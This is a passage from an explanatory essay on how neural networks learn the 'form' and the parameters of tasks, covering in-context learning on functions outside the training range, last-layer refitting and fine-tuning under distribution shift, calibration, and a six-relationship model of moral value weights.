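N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorizing fits the training data. ΔK measures how much more complex memorizing is, on a scale that the model fits to the network, and γ and a are constants. Early in training, the simpler, generalizing predictor has the advantage. The advantage of the better fit grows with N, but more slowly than N. A long list of tasks makes memorizing more complex. With three fitted numbers per setting, the model's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 with the networks' outputs on linear regression. So far, it covers only sequences from the training tasks, not new ones.

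A network can therefore predict very well in training and still lack the form, because it has learned a list of cases.

### One set of network weights

Kemp and colleagues raised the main objection in 2007: connectionist models (psychologists' term for neural networks) do not clearly distinguish knowledge at different levels of abstraction, so it is hard to tell which overhypotheses explain a network's success. Their example was a network by Colunga and Smith that learned to group solid objects by shape and non-solid substances by material. A hierarchical Bayesian model learned the same thing from two examples of each of four categories. It sorts the categories into two kinds and gives each kind its own α for shape and for material, so one can read the overhypotheses directly from the model. The network behaved much the same way, but none of its hidden units corresponds to α.

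In MAML, w₀ and wⱼ are two settings of the same network weights, so no weight belongs to one level only. In-context learning has a more visible boundary, since training sets the weights and the prompt changes only the activity they produce, but this boundary doesn't separate form from parameters. The weights of a memorizing network contain the mixes of particular urns, which are local parameters, and a network can work out the form from the prompt. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on three families of sequences without revealing which family a sequence came from. After four symbols of a new sequence, their four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of the exact Bayesian average over the three families. Transfer learning comes closest to a marked boundary, when researchers freeze some of the weights and refit the rest.

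### Testing the behavior

Even if the mechanism has no separate levels, the behavior might, and we can test whether it does. One of Feder and Urbanke's experiments closely resembles the marbles. It uses sequences made from 64 symbols, where the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next. Each symbol is like a bag, and the next symbol is a draw from that bag. In one family of sequences, all the bags share an unknown preference for certain symbols, while in another they share no such preference.

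The revealing predictions are those made when a symbol first appears, before anything has come out of its bag. In the first family, an exact Bayesian predictor can still beat a uniform guess, because the other bags reveal the shared preference. Eight-layer transformers matched the Bayesian predictor to within 0.015 bits in every condition tested. In the second family, the transformer's advantage over a uniform guess was under 0.0005 bits, as expected. A simple rule based on how often each symbol had appeared did nearly as well in the easier conditions of the first family. In a harder one, it fell 0.211 bits short of the Bayesian predictor, compared with 0.012 for the transformer.

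Two more experiments separate errors in the parameters from errors in the form. In both, each symbol stood for a pair of items, and each half of the pair followed its own rules. When Feder and Urbanke replaced both sets of rules partway through a sequence, the network's loss jumped and then declined. By the 1,024th symbol, the change still added 0.350 bits per symbol to the loss, close to the Bayesian prediction of 0.345. In the other experiment, they scrambled the labels so that the two halves, as the network had learned to read them, were no longer independent. After 1,024 symbols, the network's loss was still 2.309 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The calculated long-run excess was 2.237 bits per symbol, which more data would not remove. More evidence reduced the error in the parameters but not the error in the form, and the correction test checks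 for this difference.

The same method can show that a network lacks the form. When the code linking symbols to pairs was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian model that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training did almost as well as a Bayesian model with the existence of the pairs built in.

These networks were small, with at most 26 million weights, and the researchers had chosen the true family themselves. Nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues that earlier studies could not tell Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts.

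Matching predictions also don't determine which prior a network has. Someone sure that a coin is fair and someone sure that it has two identical faces, but not which face, both give heads a 50 percent chance on the first flip. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tell such cases apart in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* by having a network generate many long sequences from an empty prompt. The share of heads in each sequence is one sample from the network's implied prior. A prior of fair coins would produce shares near one half, while a prior of coins with identical faces would produce sequences of all heads or all tails.

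For a network trained on coins with every bias equally likely, the recovered prior and posterior closely matched the exact ones. But when a network trained on eight regression tasks was given a prompt from outside those eight, its recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing predictor nor the generalizing one. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network departs from both predictors or the method's assumptions fail on such prompts.

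### What "form" can mean for a network

The claim that a network has the right form makes sense as a claim about behavior. It means that the network's outputs depend on the right variables in the right way, even in cases left out of training, and that evidence from a new case corrects most of the remaining error. It does not mean that some layer stores the form or that the network computes a posterior. The claim also holds only within a range of conditions. Scrambling the labels made a previously right form wrong without changing any of the network's weights.

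We should be more cautious about language models, because nobody specified the family of situations in their training text. An assistant might also respond correctly to both a client's wishes and the danger to someone else without storing these considerations separately from the weight it gives each one. Further training meant to change only how much confidentiality counts could then also change which other considerations the assistant responds to.

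## What carries over when a meta-trained model meets tasks outside its training range?

Simple mathematical functions are useful for testing what a network carries into unfamiliar tasks, because the right answer is always known. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch only on linear functions of 20 inputs, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀, with coefficients drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs from one function, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. In the marble model's terms, linearity is the form, the spread of the bell curve is a population parameter, and the 20 coefficients for each prompt are local parameters.

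Twenty examples determine 20 coefficients exactly, so least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear function, makes no error with 20 or more examples. The network's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. It can't have done this by looking up a similar function from training, because even the closest of the 32 million functions it had seen would have left an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues tripled the coefficients, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.028, but tripling the inputs instead raised it to 0.58.

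A new task can differ from the training tasks in form, for example when the data follow a curve and the network has seen only straight lines. It can also have the same form but parameters outside the training range. Later experiments tested these two kinds of change separately.

### When the form changes

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on functions computed by small neural networks. They gave each transformer prompts from the other two classes, and each fitted the kind of function it was trained on to the new data. As the prompts grew longer, the error of the transformer trained on linear functions approached that of an ordinary linear model fitted to the same examples. The errors of the other two similarly approached those of models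 from their own classes.

When the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions were given functions from an unfamiliar class, they also matched linear regression in having a spike in error at 20 examples. With exactly 20 examples and 20 coefficients, a linear fit passes through every example, so any departure from a linear function makes the coefficients wildly wrong. The error falls again as more examples are added.

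As with the layered bags of marbles, more data can't fix this kind of mismatch. If the true function is y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly around zero, a learner limited to straight lines through the origin ends up predicting zero everywhere, because any slope that reduces the error on one side increases it by more on the other.

Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer on all three classes together, then tested it on functions outside those classes, such as square roots and cubics. It did about as well as the best of the three specialized transformers, which in all four tests was the one trained on small neural networks. The ability to select the best of the forms learned in training therefore carried over to new data, but no new form appeared. For a simplified case, they proved that predictions shift toward the training functions that better fit the prompt, much as a Bayesian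 learner would shift among hypotheses.

A flexible form can partly make up for not having the right one. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on small neural networks could also learn linear functions, because such networks can approximate them. But its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, when least squares had reached zero, and it needed 100 examples to reach 0.01.

Some evidence suggests that a language model has the same limit. Wang and colleagues invented a task in which a random linear rule sorted words into ten classes, and gave examples of it to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy stayed near 10 percent, which is chance. It did much better on a version in which it could copy the answer from earlier in the prompt, and a small transformer trained specifically on the sorting task learned it well. But the rule was defined on the numbers that represent words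 inside the model, so it had little in common with anything people write. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how the model would handle tasks that combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

### When the parameters leave the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found that a network that has learned to fit straight lines does not fit steep ones as easily as shallow ones. They trained transformers on polynomials, one network for each degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. At test time they widened the range of the coefficients but not the inputs. Each prompt contained between 2 and 40 examples, and because the data had no noise, two were enough to work out both coefficients of a straight line, y = a + bx.

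| Range of test coefficients | Transformer's squared error | Error of the best line with a and b between −1 and 1 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 5.7 | 0 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 32.4 | 0 |

Larger coefficients produce larger outputs, which accounts for some of the growth in error but not most of it. As a share of the average squared output, the transformer's error rose from 0.00002 at the training range to 0.37 at a range of 5 and 0.65 at a range of 10. Always answering zero would give an error of 1 on this scale. Naim and colleagues also tried a method that averages the outputs of nearby examples without assuming that the function is a line. At the widest range, its unscaled error was 2.75, about a tenth of the transformer's. The networks for higher-degree polynomials failed in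 much the same way.

#### A prior with hard limits

A Bayesian learner could also fail here. If its prior gives zero probability to coefficients above 1, their probability stays at zero whatever the evidence, because updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Given many points on the line y = 3 + 2x, the learner would settle on the closest line its prior allows, y = 1 + x.

The expected error of such a learner is easy to calculate. For a coefficient drawn evenly from −s to s, cutting it off at −1 and 1 leaves an average squared gap of (s − 1)³ / (3s). An error in b counts a third as much as an error in a, because the average of x² between −1 and 1 is one third. The expected squared error is therefore

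(1 + 1/3) × (s − 1)³ / (3s) = 4(s − 1)³ / (9s),

which gives the third column of the table.

The transformer's errors follow a similar pattern but are smaller at every range beyond the one used in training, which rules out the strict version of this explanation. Any average of lines within the limits is also within them, so a Bayesian with this prior can't have an expected error below 0.22 when the range is 2. The transformer's error was 0.04, so it extrapolated some way past its training range before it failed.

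In an earlier experiment, described in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) drew the training coefficients from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve gives every coefficient, however large, some probability, so a Bayesian with this prior would recover any line from two exact points. Their 12-layer transformer had almost no error when the test coefficients had a standard deviation of 2, but its squared error was 2.9 at a standard deviation of 5 and 73.5 at 10. Always answering zero would have given a squared error of 199 at a standard deviation of 10.

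This is good evidence that the prior isn't the whole explanation, but large coefficients are very rare under a bell curve. Of the roughly 64 million coefficients used in training, only about 37 would be expected to lie above 5 or below -5. The network may have failed because it had so little practice with such values, even though the prior allowed them.

#### Limits in the architecture

Naim, Bolte and Asher trace the failure to two features of transformers. The first is a normalization step just before the output, which rescales the network's final internal vector to a limited length. They proved that this step limits how large any given network's predictions can get, so the network can't follow a sloping line indefinitely. The second is attention, which determines how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. If one item scores far above the rest, it gets nearly all the weight.

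To measure this concentration, they calculated 1 / Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the share of attention on item j. This value equals the number of items when attention is even, and 1 when a single item gets all of it. In the first layer, the value fell to about 1.8 when the new input could be up to nine times as large as in training. They changed the new input but kept the examples ordinary, so this result doesn't show that attention also narrows when the coefficients grow.

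The more informative tests involved changing the architecture and retraining the network. The table gives the squared error on straight lines for test coefficients up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 in size.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| No final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
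| Neither attention nor final normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with regression built in | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The failure persisted without the ceiling. Other forms of attention, including one that spreads it more evenly, made little difference. The fourth network has no attention or final normalization and just averages summaries of the examples. It did worse than the standard transformer at every range. The failure therefore requires neither feature, though both may contribute to it in a standard transformer.

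In the last network, a transformer processes only the inputs, and a fixed regression formula then fits the outputs. If every output in the prompt doubles, the network's predictions double too. Naim and colleagues tested the learned procedures for this property by multiplying all the outputs in a prompt by the same factor. The predictions of both the standard transformer and the version without final normalization grew by less than that factor.

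One explanation fits all five rows, though no experiment has isolated it. The first four networks had to learn to fit a line from examples that never required a coefficient above 1. Many procedures give the same answers on those examples and different answers elsewhere, and nothing in training favored the one that works everywhere. A network trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also did badly on inputs between −1 and 0, so larger values are not the only difficulty.

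Architecture can still make a large difference under other shifts. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) moved the average input away from zero but left the distribution of coefficients unchanged. A standard transformer did badly when the shift was large. Another transformer used the same positional encoding for every position in the prompt, which made it less sensitive to the order of the examples, and it performed nearly as well as least squares.

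### Which kinds of diversity help

Training on a wider range helps a model handle larger values, up to a point, but can make it less precise on small ones. When Naim and colleagues trained on inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10, the error on straight lines with coefficients up to 10 fell from 27.06 to 0.49, but the error on lines with coefficients no larger than 1 rose from 0.000009 to 0.13. A network trained on values between −100 and 100 had errors above 2,000 even well inside that range, possibly because such large outputs are hard to train on.

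A second option is to increase the number of different tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on fixed lists of linear functions with eight inputs. As with the urns of Wurgaft and colleagues, networks trained on a short list ended up close to the memorizing predictor. Further training on the same list drew them closer to memorizing until the list reached a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. On longer lists, further training drew the networks closer to ridge regression, a version of least squares suited to any function drawn from the bell curve that generated the list.

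However, the test functions came from the same bell curve as the training list, so a longer list helped the networks generalize to other functions from that curve, but not to coefficients of an unfamiliar size.

The spread of training tasks matters separately from their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions of ten inputs and treated each function's coefficients as an arrow of length 1, so the tips of all possible arrows form a sphere. They trained networks only on functions whose arrows fell within a certain angle of a chosen pole, then tested them on the whole sphere. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well only on the part of the sphere they had trained on. Above that, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the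 threshold was about 135 degrees.

A Bayesian whose prior covers only the training region could not generalize this way, since its estimate could never point to the opposite pole. The result is less dramatic than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions a 120-degree cap covers 94 percent of the sphere. In three dimensions it covers only 75 percent, yet Goddard and colleagues found the threshold at about the same angle. The share of the sphere left out therefore doesn't seem to determine when networks generalize.

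They also trained 480 networks on sets of functions that varied in number and spread. Networks that saw few functions did badly on new ones even inside the training region. Those that saw many similar functions did well inside the region but not outside it. Only networks trained on many, widely spread functions did well across the whole sphere.

This is consistent with the failures on steep lines, because an arrow pointing toward the opposite pole is no longer than the ones in training, and its outputs are no larger on average. Networks trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also handled shorter arrows, which produce smaller outputs. Neither result is evidence that training on more directions would prepare a network for coefficients ten times as large. Goddard and colleagues also cite work in which transformers failed on functions at right angles to those in training, so models don't always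 generalize to new directions either.

None of this teaches a new form. Wang and colleagues found that adding more variety within a single class of functions did not help with other classes. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that showing a model how familiar parts can combine did help. They trained one transformer on five kinds of wave: sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. For a second transformer, they replaced sin 3x with weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x. They then tested both on sums of other waves.

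After 30 to 40 examples, the first transformer's average squared error on sums was 0.049 and the second's was 0.0015. On sums of all four basic waves, which neither had seen, the errors were 0.18 and 0.0007. The first did slightly better only on the sum of sin x and cos x, where both did well. That sum is a sine wave shifted sideways, so it required little that was new.

Training on just one kind of sum helped with most of the others. From it the model learned a missing piece of the form, that waves can be added, and it could then get the amounts from the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a version of Llama 3 further on the same functions, so its earlier training on a vast amount of text had not provided that piece. In tests on translation and on calling software tools, training on a mix of tasks also improved performance on tasks left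 out of the training.

### The right form is not enough

Whether Naim and colleagues' transformers had the right form depends on whether the form must also hold outside the training range. Within that range, they predicted points on new lines almost perfectly, so judged by behavior, they had the form. Outside it, they got the coefficients wrong even with up to 40 examples, when two would have been enough. A system can therefore have the right form for familiar cases but fail to recover the parameters of a new one, even when the prompt contains all the information it needs.

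This also complicates the correction test, in which a few local examples should shrink an error in the parameters. An error that persists after 40 examples would normally indicate a wrong form. A tester can check whether the problem is range instead by keeping the kind of task fixed and moving its parameters back toward familiar values. The transformer's errors on steep lines disappear as the lines become shallower, whereas a network that has learned only straight lines still fails on a curve with small coefficients. An assistant that ignores repeated examples of unusually strict confidentiality might likewise handle confidentiality well at ordinary levels. A tester would learn more by trying it on settings ranging from familiar to very strict than by giving it more examples from the strictest one.

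## What does transfer learning show about keeping features and refitting the rest?

Transfer learning means reusing what a network learned on one task or dataset for another. Developers usually start with a network already trained on a large general dataset and choose which of its weights to change. MAML adapts all of them, but many researchers freeze nearly the whole network and refit only the last layer. If refitting that layer is enough to make the network work in new conditions, the other layers were already good enough for those conditions.

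In a network that sorts images into two classes, the last layer computes

score(x) = v₁g₁(x) + v₂g₂(x) + … + vₖgₖ(x),

and the sign of the score decides the class of image x. The numbers g₁(x) to gₖ(x) are the image's features, and the earlier layers that compute them make up the feature extractor. One feature might respond to webbed feet and another to waves. The features determine what can affect the answer, as form does, and the weights v determine how much each feature counts, as value weights do. Nothing else in transfer learning comes as close to the distinction between form and parameters.

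The match is still loose. The feature extractor contains millions of numbers, some of which act as thresholds and would count as parameters. A feature rarely corresponds to a single consideration that a person could name. The last layer can only add, so if one consideration matters only when another is present, the extractor has to compute the combination. The population parameters also have no counterpart, because the extractor does not represent how the weights v are likely to vary from task to task.

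### Birds on the wrong background

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from land birds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images (5 percent) show a bird on the wrong kind of background.

After ordinary training, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs, had an average accuracy of 98.1 percent. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, was 74.9 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy fell to 94.2 percent, because the background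 had been a useful clue.

The original weights may have been right for the training conditions. Suppose a network has just two clues: the look of the bird, which indicates the right type 90 percent of the time, and the background, which does so 95 percent of the time. If the clues' errors are independent, the best weight for each is its log odds of being right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the bird and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the background. When the clues conflict, the network follows the background, so its accuracy is 95 percent in training but zero on birds with the wrong background. If the backgrounds are balanced, only the background's weight has to change. Its best value is then ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, which gives 90 percent accuracy on every combination of bird and background.

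Real networks have more than two clues, but Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence that their networks had already learned the features for recognizing birds. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent without retraining. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4 to 94.0 percent. A network's score for an image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the two-clue example.

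These features might have come from ImageNet, which includes many birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a smaller network from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the right answer, and the top half agreed with it in 95, 99 or 100 percent of training images. At 95 and 99 percent, a refitted last layer could identify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

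To find out why refitting works, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the original training data and the refitting data separately. Refitting generally helped only when the refitting data were better balanced. The correction to the weights therefore comes from examples of birds against backgrounds where they don't usually appear. A refitted last layer also did about as well as a whole network trained on data with the same balance, so the unbalanced training had done little harm to the features.

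Something similar may hold for language models. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes fitting simple linear layers to the internal activity of pretrained language models and reports that this activity already encodes information about people's preferences. The models may not use this information, even though a linear layer can extract it.

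### When refitting falls short

In the two-halves experiment, when the digit agreed with the right answer in every training image, a refitted last layer could no longer tell cars from trucks in the bottom half with high accuracy. Refitting still worked when the bottom half showed easier items, such as coats or dresses. Training had never required the network to use the bottom half, and whether it learned those features anyway depended on how hard they were to learn.

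Features can also be present but too weak. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. On images where the two conflict, one network went by shape 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by refitting the last layer on images without texture information. Training a whole network on those images raises it to 81.4 percent, so most of the preference for texture lies in the features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that refitting on medical data could help the groups the network handled worst, but left the network susceptible to misleading clues.

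Refitting is even harder without balanced data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that the usual fitting methods favor features whose values are more widely spread. These methods penalize the sum of the squared weights, which works like a Gaussian prior centered on zero. A feature with five times the spread needs only a fifth of the weight to have the same influence, so its penalty is one twenty-fifth as large. Backgrounds often produce such widely spread features.

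Holstege and colleagues removed the advantage by whitening the features, which means rescaling them to equal variance and removing the correlations between them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points, without any information about which images had the wrong background. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, whitening made no significant difference. The misleading clues there are words such as "no" and "never", which a classifier may also need to understand the sentences. Whitening without examples from the new conditions means guessing which weights are wrong, and the guess is sometimes bad.

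### How training can damage good features

Instead of freezing the feature extractor, developers can fine-tune the network by continuing to train all its weights on the new data. This usually works better than freezing when test conditions match the new training data. But Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that it can work worse when they differ. They tested ten shifts between training and test data, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe.

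| Method | Average accuracy in training conditions | Average accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Refit the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Refit the last layer, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features in some directions but not others. Suppose a network with a single feature predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1. The true rule for the new task is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, so only v needs to change, but x₂ is zero in every training example.

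Refitting the last layer sets v to 2 and gives the right rule. Fine-tuning from v = 0 in very small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, ending at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It leaves b₂ at 1, because b₂ has no effect on the training error. The network now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training examples perfectly but no longer weights both inputs equally, as pretraining had correctly done. Refitting the last layer first helps because fine-tuning then starts at v = 2, where there is no error to reduce, and changes nothing.

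The direct evidence for distortion is modest. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training conditions by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of images from other conditions by 0.0167. The results of the two-step method are more convincing. It moved the features less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did and was more accurate on average, as the theory predicts.

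The result does not always hold. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was more accurate than refitting on unfamiliar animals, at 71 percent against 66. It was also more accurate, at 92.3 percent against 82.7, on a test set designed to resemble the training data closely. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of the main result in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They used DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other kinds of image, training a vision transformer on one kind at a time and testing it on the rest. Refitting the last layer gave the lowest accuracy, 61 percent, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73 percent.

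On a smaller version of DomainNet, Kumar and colleagues had found refitting ahead, 79.7 percent to 55.5 percent. The two studies used different pretrained networks and amounts of data, and Li and colleagues reported the best accuracy reached at any point in training. The results probably disagree because the features differed in quality. Under the theory, refitting has the advantage only if pretraining has produced features that suit both the old conditions and the new ones, and Li and colleagues' network may have lacked good features for drawings.

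In simplified transformers, fine-tuning can also damage the ability to learn from a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies models that had learned to fit linear functions from examples. Fine-tuning all their weights on one particular function gave low error on it, but raised the error when the prompt contained examples of the same function with every coefficient reversed. Fine-tuning only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, gave the lowest error on the reversed function.

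### Which part to refit

The last layer isn't always the best part to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time on a small amount of data from the new conditions. Retraining the first block worked best for blurred or otherwise corrupted images. A middle block was best when the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels had changed, as in Waterbirds.

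They found a similar pattern in two more realistic shifts, using CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. The table gives its accuracy in the new conditions.

| Part retrained | Medical images from different hospitals | Satellite images from different regions and times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Whole network | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
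| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer only | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The hospitals differ in lighting, which affects how the network processes an image from its first layers. The later layers matter more on the satellite images, where the shape and spacing of buildings differ by region. The advantage of retraining only one part comes from having little new data, and on corrupted images it shrank as the number of examples grew.

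These results don't fit neatly into form and parameters. A network that misclassifies a blurred photograph may have suitable features for clear images and suitable weights on them, yet fail to detect the object through the blur. Similarly, an assistant could give confidentiality the right weight but fail to recognize a medical detail as confidential because the patient used slang, and giving confidentiality more weight would not help it recognize the detail.

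Fine-tuning a language model already leaves its early layers largely unchanged. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured how far internal representations moved in 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, representations moved more in layers nearer the output. This is partly because later layers normally receive larger updates. When Billa made the relative size of the updates equal across layers, the pattern clearly persisted in only 12 of 20 runs. The study measured movement rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the early layers contained the right features for the new task.

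### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A wrong weight can also make a network too confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, for which researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The formula is

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − confidence|.

In the two-clue example, the weights from training give these figures:

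| Bird and background clues | Confidence | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Conflict | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

In training, the expected calibration error is zero. With balanced backgrounds, the clues agree half the time, so the error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.58, or about 0.34. But a classifier with a low error isn't necessarily useful. One that guesses at random between two equally common classes, always with 50 percent confidence, has an error of zero.

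A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant using extra data from the training conditions. Scaling changes the network's confidence but not which answer it ranks first. In the example, it could lower the confidence from 0.68 toward 0.50 but no further, which is still far above the accuracy of 0.10. Correcting the weight on the background would fix both the answers and the confidence.

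In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested several remedies on increasingly unfamiliar data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In data on advertising clicks, they replaced some of the category labels at random. The table gives the median expected calibration error across the altered versions of each dataset.

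| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse as the images became more distorted. Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortion, but in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests its error was at least 0.18. Averaging ten separately trained networks was more reliable on images, probably because the networks' predictions differ more on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the average less confident. On the advertising data, neither method improved on the uncorrected network.

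Those networks were small by current standards. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve both accuracy and calibration outside the training conditions. Even so, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercially available language models were overconfident on average, with the most overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on the easiest ones. This would happen if the models' confidence fell too little as tasks got harder.

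In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), language models trained on people's preferences were still clearly overconfident under shift, and temperature scaling corrected only part of the error. Training aimed at calibration carries over better. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a method that improved the calibration of reasoning models on tests unlike their training data, including questions about obscure facts. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on mathematics with a different method improved calibration on science and trivia questions, though confidence still didn't fully match accuracy.

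A correction learned in one setting can also make calibration worse in another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of estimating confidence from how often a model's repeated answers agree. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, the best method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, versus 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities. Another version learned from one set of questions how token probabilities relate to agreement. It did well on similar questions but was less well calibrated than the uncorrected probabilities on a different kind of mathematics problem.

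## Do human values have a form that can be learned separately from their weights?

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew the right form because they had chosen it, whether it was a straight line or a rule that the bird matters and the background doesn't. But nobody chose the form of human values. An AI system could hardly get the form right and only the parameters wrong unless human values have a form that people largely share. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed more than one candidate for that form.

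### Six relationships and their weights

Some societies see favoring relatives as corruption, while in others it would be shameful to hire a stranger over one's own brother. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, treat such disagreements as differences in value weights. In their model, everyone weighs the same six things: their own welfare, and the welfare of their kin, their group, people they have a cooperative relationship with, members of a wider cooperative community, and people in general. The utility of an outcome for person i is

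Uᵢ = sᵢRᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼRⱼ.

Rᵢ is the welfare that i gets from the outcome, sᵢ is the weight i puts on their own welfare, and aᵢⱼ is how much i values person j. This last number depends on how the two are related:

aᵢⱼ = Σₚ wᵢₚfₚ(i, j) + φᵢⱼ.

Here fₚ is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢₚ is the weight i gives that relationship. The term φᵢⱼ covers special attachments, such as a child's to a parent.

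Suppose Ana and Ben can each give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 20. Neither has any special attachments or cooperative relationships. The last two columns give the utility of helping, compared with doing nothing.

| | Self | Kin | Group | Everyone | Helping a sister | Helping a stranger from another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
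| Ben | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +3.2 | +0.8 |

A sister counts as kin, as a group member and as a person, so both Ana and Ben value theirs at 0.6. The utility of helping her is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.2. Watching them help their sisters a hundred times would not show how they differ, but watching a single decision about a stranger probably would.

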